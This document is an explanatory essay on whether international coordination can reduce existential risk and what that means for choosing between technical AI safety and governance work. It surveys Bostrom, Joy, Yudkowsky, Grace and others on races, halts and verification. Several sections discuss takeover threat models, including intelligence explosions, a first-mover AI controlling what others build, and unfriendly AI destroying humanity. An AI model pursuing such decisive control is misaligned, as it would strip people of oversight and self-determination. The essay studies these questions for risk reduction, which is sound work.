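# Can International Coordination Reduce Existential Risk? The Debate and Its Effect on AI Safety Priorities

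## What international coordination on existential risk would involve

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguished such risks from global disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. Some existential risks seem too big for any one country to remove, and writers on the subject have disagreed since about 2000 over whether states will act together in time. The answer affects what people who want to lower the risk should work on.

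Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, including a nuclear war or pandemic from which advanced civilisation never recovers, an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. The usual argument counts the good lives that would never happen, but those who give such lives little weight, or who care much more about suffering than about happiness, need not accept it. On most views, though, states have enough reason to prevent the deaths of everyone now alive, so we can assess international coordination without first settling population ethics.

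Natural hazards probably account for little of the existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. He expected most of the risk to come from future technology, including advanced biotechnology, machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom, some of which might copy themselves). He wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied it, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. This kind of risk also makes diplomacy difficult. Governments often tighten rules after a disaster, but an existential disaster may leave them no chance to do so, so they have to reach any agreement before there is proof that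 it is necessary.

### Why each state would rather someone else paid

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Whiteside's (2009) review of *Why Cooperate?* gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light benefits every ship. A global public good has both properties worldwide. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish don't qualify, because each fleet's catch leaves fewer fish for the others.

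A lower risk of extinction is a clear example of a public good. It protects countries that contributed nothing as much as those that paid, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people now alive. A state that receives 5% of the benefit gains $5 billion, so it would lose $5 billion by paying for the measure alone, even though the benefit to the world is ten times the cost. If every state is in that position, none will pay for the measure on its own.

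If one state instead had a 25% share, it would gain $25 billion and should be willing to pay the whole cost, whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety this way. They caution that great powers acting without consulting one another may also set off a race, which could undo part of the benefit.

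The shortfall in risk reduction is worse because future people, who would benefit most from humanity's survival, can't pay anyone for it. Bostrom concluded that even a world state might capture only the small fraction of the benefits that goes to its living citizens. So a world government would solve free-riding between countries but not between generations.

Global public goods also differ in how many countries have to take part. The economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods into five kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to AI. Barrett uses "coordination" narrowly, for cases where countries only need to pick the same standard.

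| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Disease eradication | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
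| Coordination (narrow sense) | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries join |

### An asteroid and a dangerous technology

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet. NASA tested one method in 2022 by deliberately crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 151 metres across, shortening the moonlet's orbit around a larger asteroid (ABC News, *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA*, 2026). A European probe, Hera, is now inspecting the damage. Greenwood (2026), in *First close-up look at asteroid NASA knocked off course*, quotes the head of the Hera mission as saying that the two spacecraft began as a coordinated pair, one to deflect and one to measure. Cooperation therefore improved the experiment, but NASA deflected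 the moonlet on its own.

DART doesn't prove that anyone could stop an asteroid big enough to end humanity. Bostrom's 2002 paper put the minimum size for that at probably more than a kilometre, and a body one kilometre wide has roughly 300 times the volume of Dimorphos. This is an engineering problem, which a treaty wouldn't solve. Politics still matters a little, because leaders would rather see some other capable country pay, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of *Why Cooperate?*.

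When several states are each able to build a technology that could do irreversible harm, a single defector could cancel the benefits of a ban for everyone. Bostrom's example in 2002 was a destructive form of nanotechnology. If most countries banned it and a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it, it is hard to see what the ban would achieve.

As more states become capable of acting, the chance that at least one tries to deflect an asteroid rises, but so does the chance that at least one builds a dangerous technology. Suppose ten states can deflect an asteroid and each independently has a 30% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If ten states can build the dangerous technology and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

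(These sums treat each state's choice as independent of the rest, which is plainly wrong. States watch one another. If one seems to be cheating, others become more likely to cheat, and if one makes a promise that the others can believe, restraint costs them less. A treaty is an attempt to make use of exactly this dependence, so 60% is no forecast of how a treaty would do.)

The number of possible builders also matters a great deal, and for AI it may be small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules for the most advanced systems could focus on five to ten companies, and that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms. His argument assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run AI. He accepts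 that his proposals lose much of their point if better algorithms let smaller groups do the same work.

### The forms of coordination, from weakest to strongest

International coordination means joint action or joint restraint by states. The forms listed below run roughly from least to most restrictive of states' freedom of action.

- Shared information: governments pool evidence and otherwise promise nothing, as with the scientific reports, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that accompany the international AI summits.
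- Incident hotlines: rivals keep a line open for emergencies, such as the channel for AI incidents in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
- Common standards: states apply the same rules or tests at home, which Belfield hopes will grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.
- Treaties with inspection: states accept limits and let outsiders check, as they do with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
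- A joint project: states develop the technology together instead of racing, as in Belfield's proposal for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.
- World government: one authority makes the rules and enforces them, a "silver bullet" that AI Impacts thought unlikely to arrive before superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks).

The weak forms are easier to get and they do less. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. It can't stop a government that has decided to build something. The US–China agreement of September 2026 is modest in just this way: in the official statements that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, the two sides set up the incident channel and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". (The White House version has "SI", for Super Intelligence, where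 the Chinese one has "AI". Since that month the US government has used the term for all AI.)

A stronger form of coordination does not always include more countries. A project limited to the United States and its allies would end competition among its members, but China might see it as another, larger rival. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. He expects the whole structure to grow step by step over years or decades, as the rules for nuclear energy did. That is a reasonable view of how institutions develop, but the structure would help only if dangerous AI systems take that long to arrive.

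### What "feasible" has to mean

Asking whether coordination is feasible raises at least five questions: whether states can reach an agreement, verify compliance, enforce the agreement against violators, maintain it for long enough, and avoid creating a worse danger by doing so.

States can fail to reach an agreement even if all of them would be better off with one. Suppose a treaty is worthless unless ten particular states sign. Each of them can then demand a large share of the total gain in exchange for signing, and the demands may add up to more than the whole gain. Bostrom warned in 2002 that such strategic bargaining could make it impossible to buy off every holdout.

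Verification, or checking compliance, depends on how easily outsiders can detect the forbidden activity. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but Bostrom feared that nanotechnology would need neither. Training the most advanced AI takes huge, visible and expensive facilities, which is why Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing.

Enforcement is difficult because no authority stands above states, so the parties to an agreement have to punish one another. One way is to restrict trade. Anomaly describes how the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, used the threat of trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or broke its rules. Belfield proposes denying advanced chips to countries that don't accept the rules.

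How long an agreement must last depends on its aim. A halt, meaning an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, would have to last only until stated conditions were met, such as researchers having reliable safety methods. A ban on a weapon with no possible defence would have to last indefinitely. The required duration matters because the risk of collapse accumulates. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about an 82% chance of surviving ten years and about a 36% chance of surviving fifty.

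The question of whether coordination could create worse dangers arises because the definition of existential risk includes a permanent tyranny. Bostrom noted that coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population would bring very significant existential risks of its own unless it had adequate safeguards.

An agreement has to pass all five tests, and improving it on one can weaken it on another. Intrusive inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also make governments less willing to sign and bring the agreement closer to the surveillance that worried Bostrom. Whether an agreement passes also depends on the form of coordination, so someone who is confident about hotlines may not disagree with someone who has no hope of a halt. Coordination pessimism is the view that states will not reach and keep a *strong enough* agreement in time, and the strength needed depends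 on the risk.

### Technical AI safety and AI governance

People who want to reduce existential risk from AI can choose between two broad kinds of work, technical safety and governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on detecting when they don't. Its central part is alignment, the problem of giving a system the right goals and having it act on them. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of these. It includes international treaties, for example, and national laws that make companies report their largest training runs.

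Technical work and governance overlap. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Designing that test is technical work, and its purpose is to make a rule enforceable.

People and money are limited, though, and a researcher can't spend the same years on both alignment and inspection regimes. Bostrom argued in 2013 that altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that achieve much less than others would. The value of a year of work is roughly the chance that the approach can succeed at all, multiplied by how much one more year improves the odds, multiplied by the risk that success would remove. If states are never going to agree, the first number is close to zero for work on treaties, so that work has little value however skilled the diplomats are.

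On this view, pessimism about coordination favours technical work. AI Impacts classed the technical problems of AI safety, taken in isolation, as a "single best effort" good like asteroid defence, because one capable group might solve them without anyone's permission. It classed protection against one country seizing the benefits of superintelligence as a matter of mutual restraint, and suggested that the same kind of restraint could prevent a race.

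A safety method protects the world only if everyone who can build a dangerous system uses it, and a developer who fears losing a race may skip it. That risk depends largely on how much time the method adds. If a safe system takes a few extra days to build, rivals will probably adopt the method on their own, but if it takes an extra year, they may need an agreement.

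## The early case that agreement cannot be relied on

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired asking humanity to give up some technologies in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics before anyone had built them. He feared that the products of these fields might copy themselves, and that people might need only knowledge to do enormous harm with them, whereas a nuclear weapon takes uranium or plutonium. The new technologies were also being developed by companies that stood to make a lot of money, while governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

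Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had first ruled out the alternatives. Moving to other planets, he argued, would abandon most people, and the colonists might take the same dangers with them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield against runaway nanomachines that would act like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nobody could build defences against any of the three technologies in time.

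Joy knew that attempts at international control had failed before. The Baruch Plan of 1946 grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and an arms race followed. He found a more hopeful example in biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally because it reasoned that they would take great effort to invent and very little to copy. A convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for the new technologies, because inspectors struggle most when forbidden work looks like legitimate work. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets, but he thought the problem of checking compliance could be solved.

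Biological weapons are a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The United States could stop alone because it expected to be safer without the weapons. A company with a profitable product doesn't have that reason to stop, and neither does a state whose rival is building the same thing. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply posted on Extropy.org in May, dismissed Joy's thoughts about relinquishment as "unrealistic". Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but had more specific reasons to doubt his remedy.

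### What Bostrom proposed instead

Bostrom discussed these questions with Joy while working on his 2002 paper. His policy advice there first recommended an international framework in which everyone fairly shared the cost of reducing existential risk, or, failing that, one that at least supplied roughly the right amount of protection. He doubted that states would manage it, partly because of the holdouts and unscrupulous countries described earlier. He also pointed out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

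Bostrom accepted force as a last resort against states that refused to cooperate. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, because most of the underlying research is public. Designs for destructive self-copying machines are already on the internet, and a reliable defence is much harder to build than the weapon. Bostrom hoped that most states would agree to restrict the uses of assemblers and monitor them thoroughly until defences were ready, and would then put pressure on any state that refused. If persuasion failed, they would threaten or use force, though no more than necessary, and might afterwards compensate the people of the country they had attacked. In his view, a state that pressed ahead without adequate regulation would already have committed an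 act of aggression.

Under this plan, the members of a strong coalition have to agree and can then compel everyone else. But it works only against states the coalition can safely coerce. An attack on a nuclear power's laboratories could start the sort of war that Bostrom counted among the existential risks. A known policy of pre-emption would also give weaker states a reason to hide their work or to hurry. Bostrom himself worried that democracies would find it hard to act before they had visible proof of the danger, and he wanted the public to think through the moral question beforehand.

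Bostrom was most pessimistic about technologies with large commercial potential. If such a technology is feasible, he wrote, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He added that a watertight ban is exceedingly difficult when there are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories.

Bostrom thought, however, that imperfect enforcement might be enough for a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas one breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. Suppose a ban prevents 990 of the 1,000 violations that would otherwise happen. If each violation does the same small amount of damage, the ban removes 99% of the harm, but if any single violation can destroy the biosphere, the ten that remain could still do so.

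Because Bostrom expected some people to evade bans, he looked for ways to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The great advantage is that speeding something up needs no treaty, since one government or foundation can pay for a vaccine even if nobody else helps. Slowing something down still depends on other people, so the approach only partly avoids the coordination problem.

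Bostrom applied differential development to AI by listing superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that if it came early, it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology was dangerous and defences weren't ready. Someone who regards AI as the dangerous technology and safety research as the protection can use the same principle to argue for slowing AI down, since it doesn't specify which technologies belong in which category.

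He still thought that the long-term dangers of nanotechnology might require a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do. He recommended moving gradually from national security through unilateral strength towards "an integrated international security system" that could prevent arms races, though he left open which policies would achieve this. In 2019 he argued about global governance at much greater length in the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. In a footnote to the earlier paper, he gave a separate reason for favouring research, which was that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the study of existential risk but very little to world peace. That is advice about where a small budget goes furthest, and it would hold even if peace were quite achievable.

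The paper's appendix also introduces the singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom gave two examples, a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument relies on something like the second.

### Yudkowsky's argument for making the first AI safe

Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out his strategic argument in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By "Friendly AI" he meant, roughly, AI that has goals good for humanity and keeps them as it improves itself. He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

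- A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, money and determination to complete a specific task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as most of a country's voters or most countries in the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or a small group can ruin it.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes work, but they take decades and considerable luck, and history books make success look likelier than it is because they mostly record the movements that had an impact. Local strategies are usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

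The kind of strategy that could work for AI depends on how much damage one AI can do and how much protection Friendly AIs can give. Yudkowsky regarded both as facts about the technology that people can't choose, and he considered four combinations of the two.

| Harm that one unfriendly AI can do | Protection that Friendly AIs can give | Strategy required |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a global catastrophe | One of them, with human institutions, can hold off the unfriendly ones | Local and easy |
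| Less than a global catastrophe | A majority of them can hold off a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The destruction of humanity | The first one can prevent any later AI from doing this | Local and extremely hard |
| The destruction of humanity | None can stop people from building one AI after another | Unanimous, so impossible |

He called the extremely hard local case a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. To illustrate the impossible case, he noted that if you keep dealing from a deck of cards, you eventually deal the ace of clubs.

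With these distinctions in place, his argument has five steps.

1. There will probably be a first-mover effect, because an AI that can improve itself may suddenly become far more capable than anything else.
2. If so, one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't help that most developers are careful.
3. Slowing down a dangerous technology is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting it tends to require an impossible unanimous one.
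4. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy.
5. Therefore people should work on the technical problem, with the aim that "The first AI must be Friendly".

Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in AI intelligence were likely, but he declined to give narrow confidence intervals and tried to make a plan that would still work if he was wrong. If AI turns out to improve slowly, he argued, people can switch to making *most* AIs Friendly, and the technical preparation will still be useful. A plan that assumes slow improvement would fail catastrophically if a jump came. Someone who gives sudden jumps only a 10% chance might therefore still want to prepare for them.

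### Would one AI pull far ahead of the rest?

The idea behind the first step predates Yudkowsky's work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

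Yudkowsky wrote of self-improvement reaching "criticality", a term from nuclear physics. A simple sum shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose every gain in an AI's ability lets it find a further gain *k* times as large. If the first gain is 1, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. With *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. So a small improvement in an AI's research ability could turn modest progress into runaway progress.

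The sum treats *k* as constant, but it won't stay constant, because the easy improvements run out and physics sets limits. The sum also leaves out how long each round takes, which might be a day or a year. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) listed three ways a sudden jump could happen. Researchers might find a way to run human-level AI on far less hardware, AIs might use fast hardware to design still faster hardware, or AIs might become good enough to improve their own software quickly. A jump through software could be very fast because the computers already exist, while new hardware should take longer because somebody has to manufacture it.

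Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of how a small difference between minds can produce an enormous difference in power. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, yet *Homo sapiens* ended up with all the technology because we reached it a little earlier.

The analogy is much weaker as evidence that one AI project would leave the others behind. AI companies can read their rivals' research, hire their experts and buy their tools, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected improvements to spread among many developers and through the wider economy, so no single project would overtake the world.

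Hanson's picture fits the record better so far, since several companies have stayed fairly close to one another as AI has improved. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when AI itself improves AI. Developers are only now entering that stage, so the earlier record can't settle the matter.

Gradual progress in AI wouldn't by itself make the problem majoritarian, either. If one misused system can help to design an unstoppable virus, a single defector is still enough for a catastrophe, and with gradual progress there is no first mover to prevent it, which is the impossible case in the table. The balance between attack and defence therefore matters at least as much as the speed of progress. Yudkowsky was gloomy about that balance too, noting that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests and that there was still no shield that could deflect a nuclear explosion.

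### Does a halt need everyone?

Yudkowsky, using Joy's word, wrote that "halting or relinquishing" a technology tends to require unanimity, because if one breach is fatal, everyone must comply. But people can be made to comply without agreeing. Laws against bomb-making don't depend on the consent of would-be bombers. Bostrom's coalition would have applied the same approach to states, with willing members compelling the unwilling. Such a halt would still need the agreement of any state too powerful for the others to coerce, which for AI certainly includes the United States and China. Getting both to agree may be very hard, but it is a different problem from getting all of humanity to agree.

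The number of people who have to comply also depends on what it takes to build the technology. Yudkowsky expected insight to matter a great deal, and he thought more computing power was harmful because it lets people build AI with less understanding. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If a few clever people with ordinary computers can build a dangerous AI, there may be thousands of potential defectors, and inspectors are unlikely to find them. If it takes a huge data center, the number is closer to Belfield's estimate of five to ten companies.

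The most advanced AI now depends on specialised chips and very large plants, so it doesn't meet the conditions under which Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be hardest. But it does have enormous commercial potential, which is the other part of his argument. His paper therefore gives good reason to expect strong pressure against a halt on AI, and weaker reason to expect that violators could hide.

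A halt can delay the development of a dangerous system even if some developers evade it. Suppose all the large developers stop, and one hidden project has 1% of the compute that such a system would need today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the project will have enough compute in about 6.6 years (log₂ 100), or in two years if they cut it tenfold every year. The delay could be longer, because the halt should slow those improvements by reducing the number of people working on them.

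Yudkowsky classed slowing a technology down as difficult rather than impossible, and in his terms an imperfect halt is a way of slowing it down. His objection still largely applies to permanent relinquishment, which has to hold against every future defector, but it applies much less to a temporary halt that gives researchers time to develop safety methods.

### What the local strategy asks of one group

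Yudkowsky's comparison between a hundred million dollars and a global political change is not quite fair, because it sets the difficulty of funding a technical project against the difficulty of completing a political one. He should have compared each project's chance of success, and he described the technical challenge as extremely difficult. One team has to make its AI Friendly at the first attempt and finish before any less careful developer does. If the most capable AI needs vast amounts of compute, a group that wants to build it first also needs far more than a hundred million dollars.

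The strategy is local only in who carries it out. Sotala and Yampolskiy stressed that any proposal needs a way to ensure that most or nearly all human-level AIs are safe, not just some, or to prevent the others from doing considerable harm. In Yudkowsky's plan, the first Friendly AI does this, which makes it very like Bostrom's singleton. The plan still involves control over what everyone else may build, but it moves that control from governments to a machine, and a small group decides how the machine works.

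Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew at the time. He points out that in cryptography, experts have published security proofs that a whole research community had the chance to check, and years later somebody has found that one of the assumptions was wrong. A small team working quickly and in secret on a much less understood problem would get far less scrutiny. He also doubts that such a team could find any legitimate way to decide on behalf of the world.

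One commenter on the post defends the plan by arguing that somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later. He thinks an international project would probably make the same mistakes, and that if it waited for a global consensus, someone else would build superintelligence first. He says he expects superintelligence to need ideas and not much compute. The same assumption makes a halt look hopeless, so much of this dispute depends on the factual question of what it takes to build the technology. Another commenter replies that a careful team could work on the problem and not build anything if it failed. This is a better defence of alignment research than of racing, because researchers can study how to make AI safe without trying to be first.

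Technical preparation, the insurance in Yudkowsky's argument, also protects against only one kind of mistake. It remains useful if AI improves more slowly than he expected, but it won't be enough if the technical problem takes longer to solve than the time available. In that case, the world will need the delay that he thought was so hard to get. Someone unsure which will happen has a reason to support both technical work and efforts to secure a delay.

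### Races and collaboration in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom gave collaboration more attention in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was concerned about races, in which each project accepts more risk for fear of being overtaken, and he used a simple model to illustrate the danger. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety effort. The team with the best performance builds the first superintelligence, which is more dangerous the less effort that team put into safety.

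Suppose two teams are equally capable and each chooses a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either can win by cutting its level to 0.49, then the other can win by cutting to 0.48, and so on until both reach 0. If one team has a lead of 0.4 in capability, it can keep its safety level at almost 0.4 and still beat a rival at 0. Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this model.

The model also has a surprising implication: teams that know exactly how they compare with their rivals may take more risk than teams that don't, because they can see what they would gain by cutting corners on safety. This is awkward for supporters of agreements, since agreements usually depend on openness. The result suggests that governments should be careful about sharing news of each other's progress before they have agreed on limits. It doesn't show that inspections under an agreement are harmful,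 because the teams in the model have no agreement.

Bostrom thought that collaboration could reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, avoid violent conflict and help researchers share ideas. He also proposed a "common good principle" under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could start by promising to share any profits above some extremely high level. Such a promise costs little while the company is unlikely ever to earn that much, so it is easier to make early.

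Some of his readers were not persuaded. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for a reading group on the book, asked whether a plausible amount of effort could prevent a race. One participant answered that, given human nature, the only hope was to start collaborating early and intertwine the projects so closely that no party could cheat and take the prize for itself.

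## The case that coordination is feasible and was dismissed too soon

Some people who took the early warnings about AI seriously were less sure that treaties were hopeless. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, and their critics replied that competition between countries would defeat it, sometimes pointing to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) asked how closely controlling AI resembles controlling nuclear weapons.

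In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. A new nuclear power is dangerous, but the existing ones can deter it and protect their allies. A state that sets off an intelligence explosion endangers everybody, because it might cause a catastrophe by accident or become strong enough to disarm its rivals. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, between 1945 and 1964. With AI, even a short lead could be enough to disarm rivals, because if AI speeds up research enough, a few months could amount to many generations of technology.

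The obstacles are greater too. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, and no rare materials that would reveal it, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

Both halves of that answer depend on AI progress becoming very fast. Faster progress makes a treaty more valuable to everyone, but it also makes cheating more valuable to any one state, so high stakes alone don't make agreement more likely. The worry about inspectors is weaker now that leading developers need huge data centers.

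Brian Tomasik gave diplomacy a little more weight in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected governments to take control of AI development, or at least become close partners in it, before the technology became very powerful. Hostility between governments would then directly increase the danger, because rivals would skimp on safety and be more willing to use AI as a weapon. Tomasik concluded that people comparing charities should consider how each one affects international cooperation, and he suggested research on verification and on how arms races start. But he suspected that technical research like MIRI's had higher expected value, and he recommended work on cooperation mainly to donors who didn't want to fund MIRI.

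### Grace's complaint about ambition

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, made a much more forceful case at the end of 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). If people might build a machine that kills everyone, one obvious response is to try to stop them, and Grace complained that the people around her had barely considered this. In her caricature, they spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, give up because it is too hard, and then reject persuading developers to stop as too ambitious.

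The complaint weakens one argument for technical work, because people had spent years looking for ways around the obstacles to alignment but had treated the obstacles to restraint as final. It doesn't prove that slowing AI down is feasible, since both plans could be hopeless. Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI were probably a good idea, but she said she could go either way and mainly wanted people to think about it.

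She used "slowing AI" to cover cutting funding for the whole field, moving researchers to safer kinds of AI, and halting some kinds of work until developers were confident it was safe. Some of her methods need no treaty. For example, governments could restrict the supply of chips, companies could agree on when to pause, and journals could check results and record who found them without publishing the details.

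Grace also suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, dismissing rules that can't stop every dangerous project and delays that can't last forever. Yudkowsky had argued that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Grace replied that a couple of years might be well worth having. Safety researchers would get more done, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She also thought that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies for much longer.

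The word "coordination" may make people too pessimistic, because it suggests a treaty that every country signs and is always tempted to break. Grace pointed out that almost everyone in the world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because they know it would be bad for them. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes either, even though some people find them more attractive, because it would now seem odd. If AI is very likely to kill its builders, spreading good information might be enough to stop them. If the danger is less clear, stigma and similar laws in many countries could still help a lot.

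The comparison with sand works only if the builders agree about the danger. AI is different because it has been useful and profitable at every stage so far, and people disagree about which future system would be deadly. Stigma doesn't need full agreement, but it works best on people whose behaviour others can see. It might persuade a young researcher not to join an AI company, but would do much less to stop a secret military project.

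### Two technologies that people held back

Grace listed many valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning, new recreational drugs and vaccines against strep A. She said that strep A, a bacterium, kills 500,000 people a year, and that US regulators banned human trials of the vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She added that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

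These examples are good evidence that people don't always build whatever is useful. How relevant they are to AI depends on who held back and what they gave up, which differs a lot from case to case.

In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace described one of her favourite examples, the research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). In the 1970s some scientists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Others realised that the altered bacteria might spread from person to person and called for a moratorium, which held even though many scientists disliked it. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments into classes, wrote safety rules for each, and prohibited some experiments.

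Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work before anyone has been hurt, which Bostrom doubted democracies could do. But the people who had to agree were mostly scientists in one young field, and they soon resumed work under the new rules. They also acted before large companies depended on the research. Grace said in the same interview that slowing a technology is probably easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the following year. That may well have been good advice for AI when she gave it, but AI companies have since grown much larger, so Asilomar is now a weaker guide to what they would accept.

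Human genetic modification is a better test of whether rival countries can hold back. Grace noted that countries barely pursue it, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement about it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there. This is evidence that governments with very different politics can adopt similar rules, and that the rules can survive a violation.

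But countries give up little by not editing embryos. A country that edited them today would wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, which would give its rivals time to respond, whereas an advantage in AI could arrive within months. A forbidden AI might also do far more harm to the rest of the world than a forbidden birth, which does little. So the example supports Grace's claim that norms can cross borders, but it doesn't show that they would hold when a rival could gain a decisive lead.

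### A race that nobody survives

Many people who think AI is dangerous still want their own side to race, because otherwise somebody worse might win. Grace answered that a reckless rival is no reason to race if the winner's AI would kill everyone, because the winner would gain nothing. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, the winner can take the loser's wealth.

Few people are certain of disaster, so she also worked through a milder case with invented numbers. Two players have 10 units of wealth each, and building AI costs 1 unit. If either of them builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one of them built, that player takes the other's 10 units. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9 half the time and loses 11 half the time, for an average loss of 1. The average results for one player are:

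| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does better by matching its rival, so neither wants to stop building alone or to start building when both are holding back. An agreement would therefore be fairly stable once each side believed that the other was keeping it.

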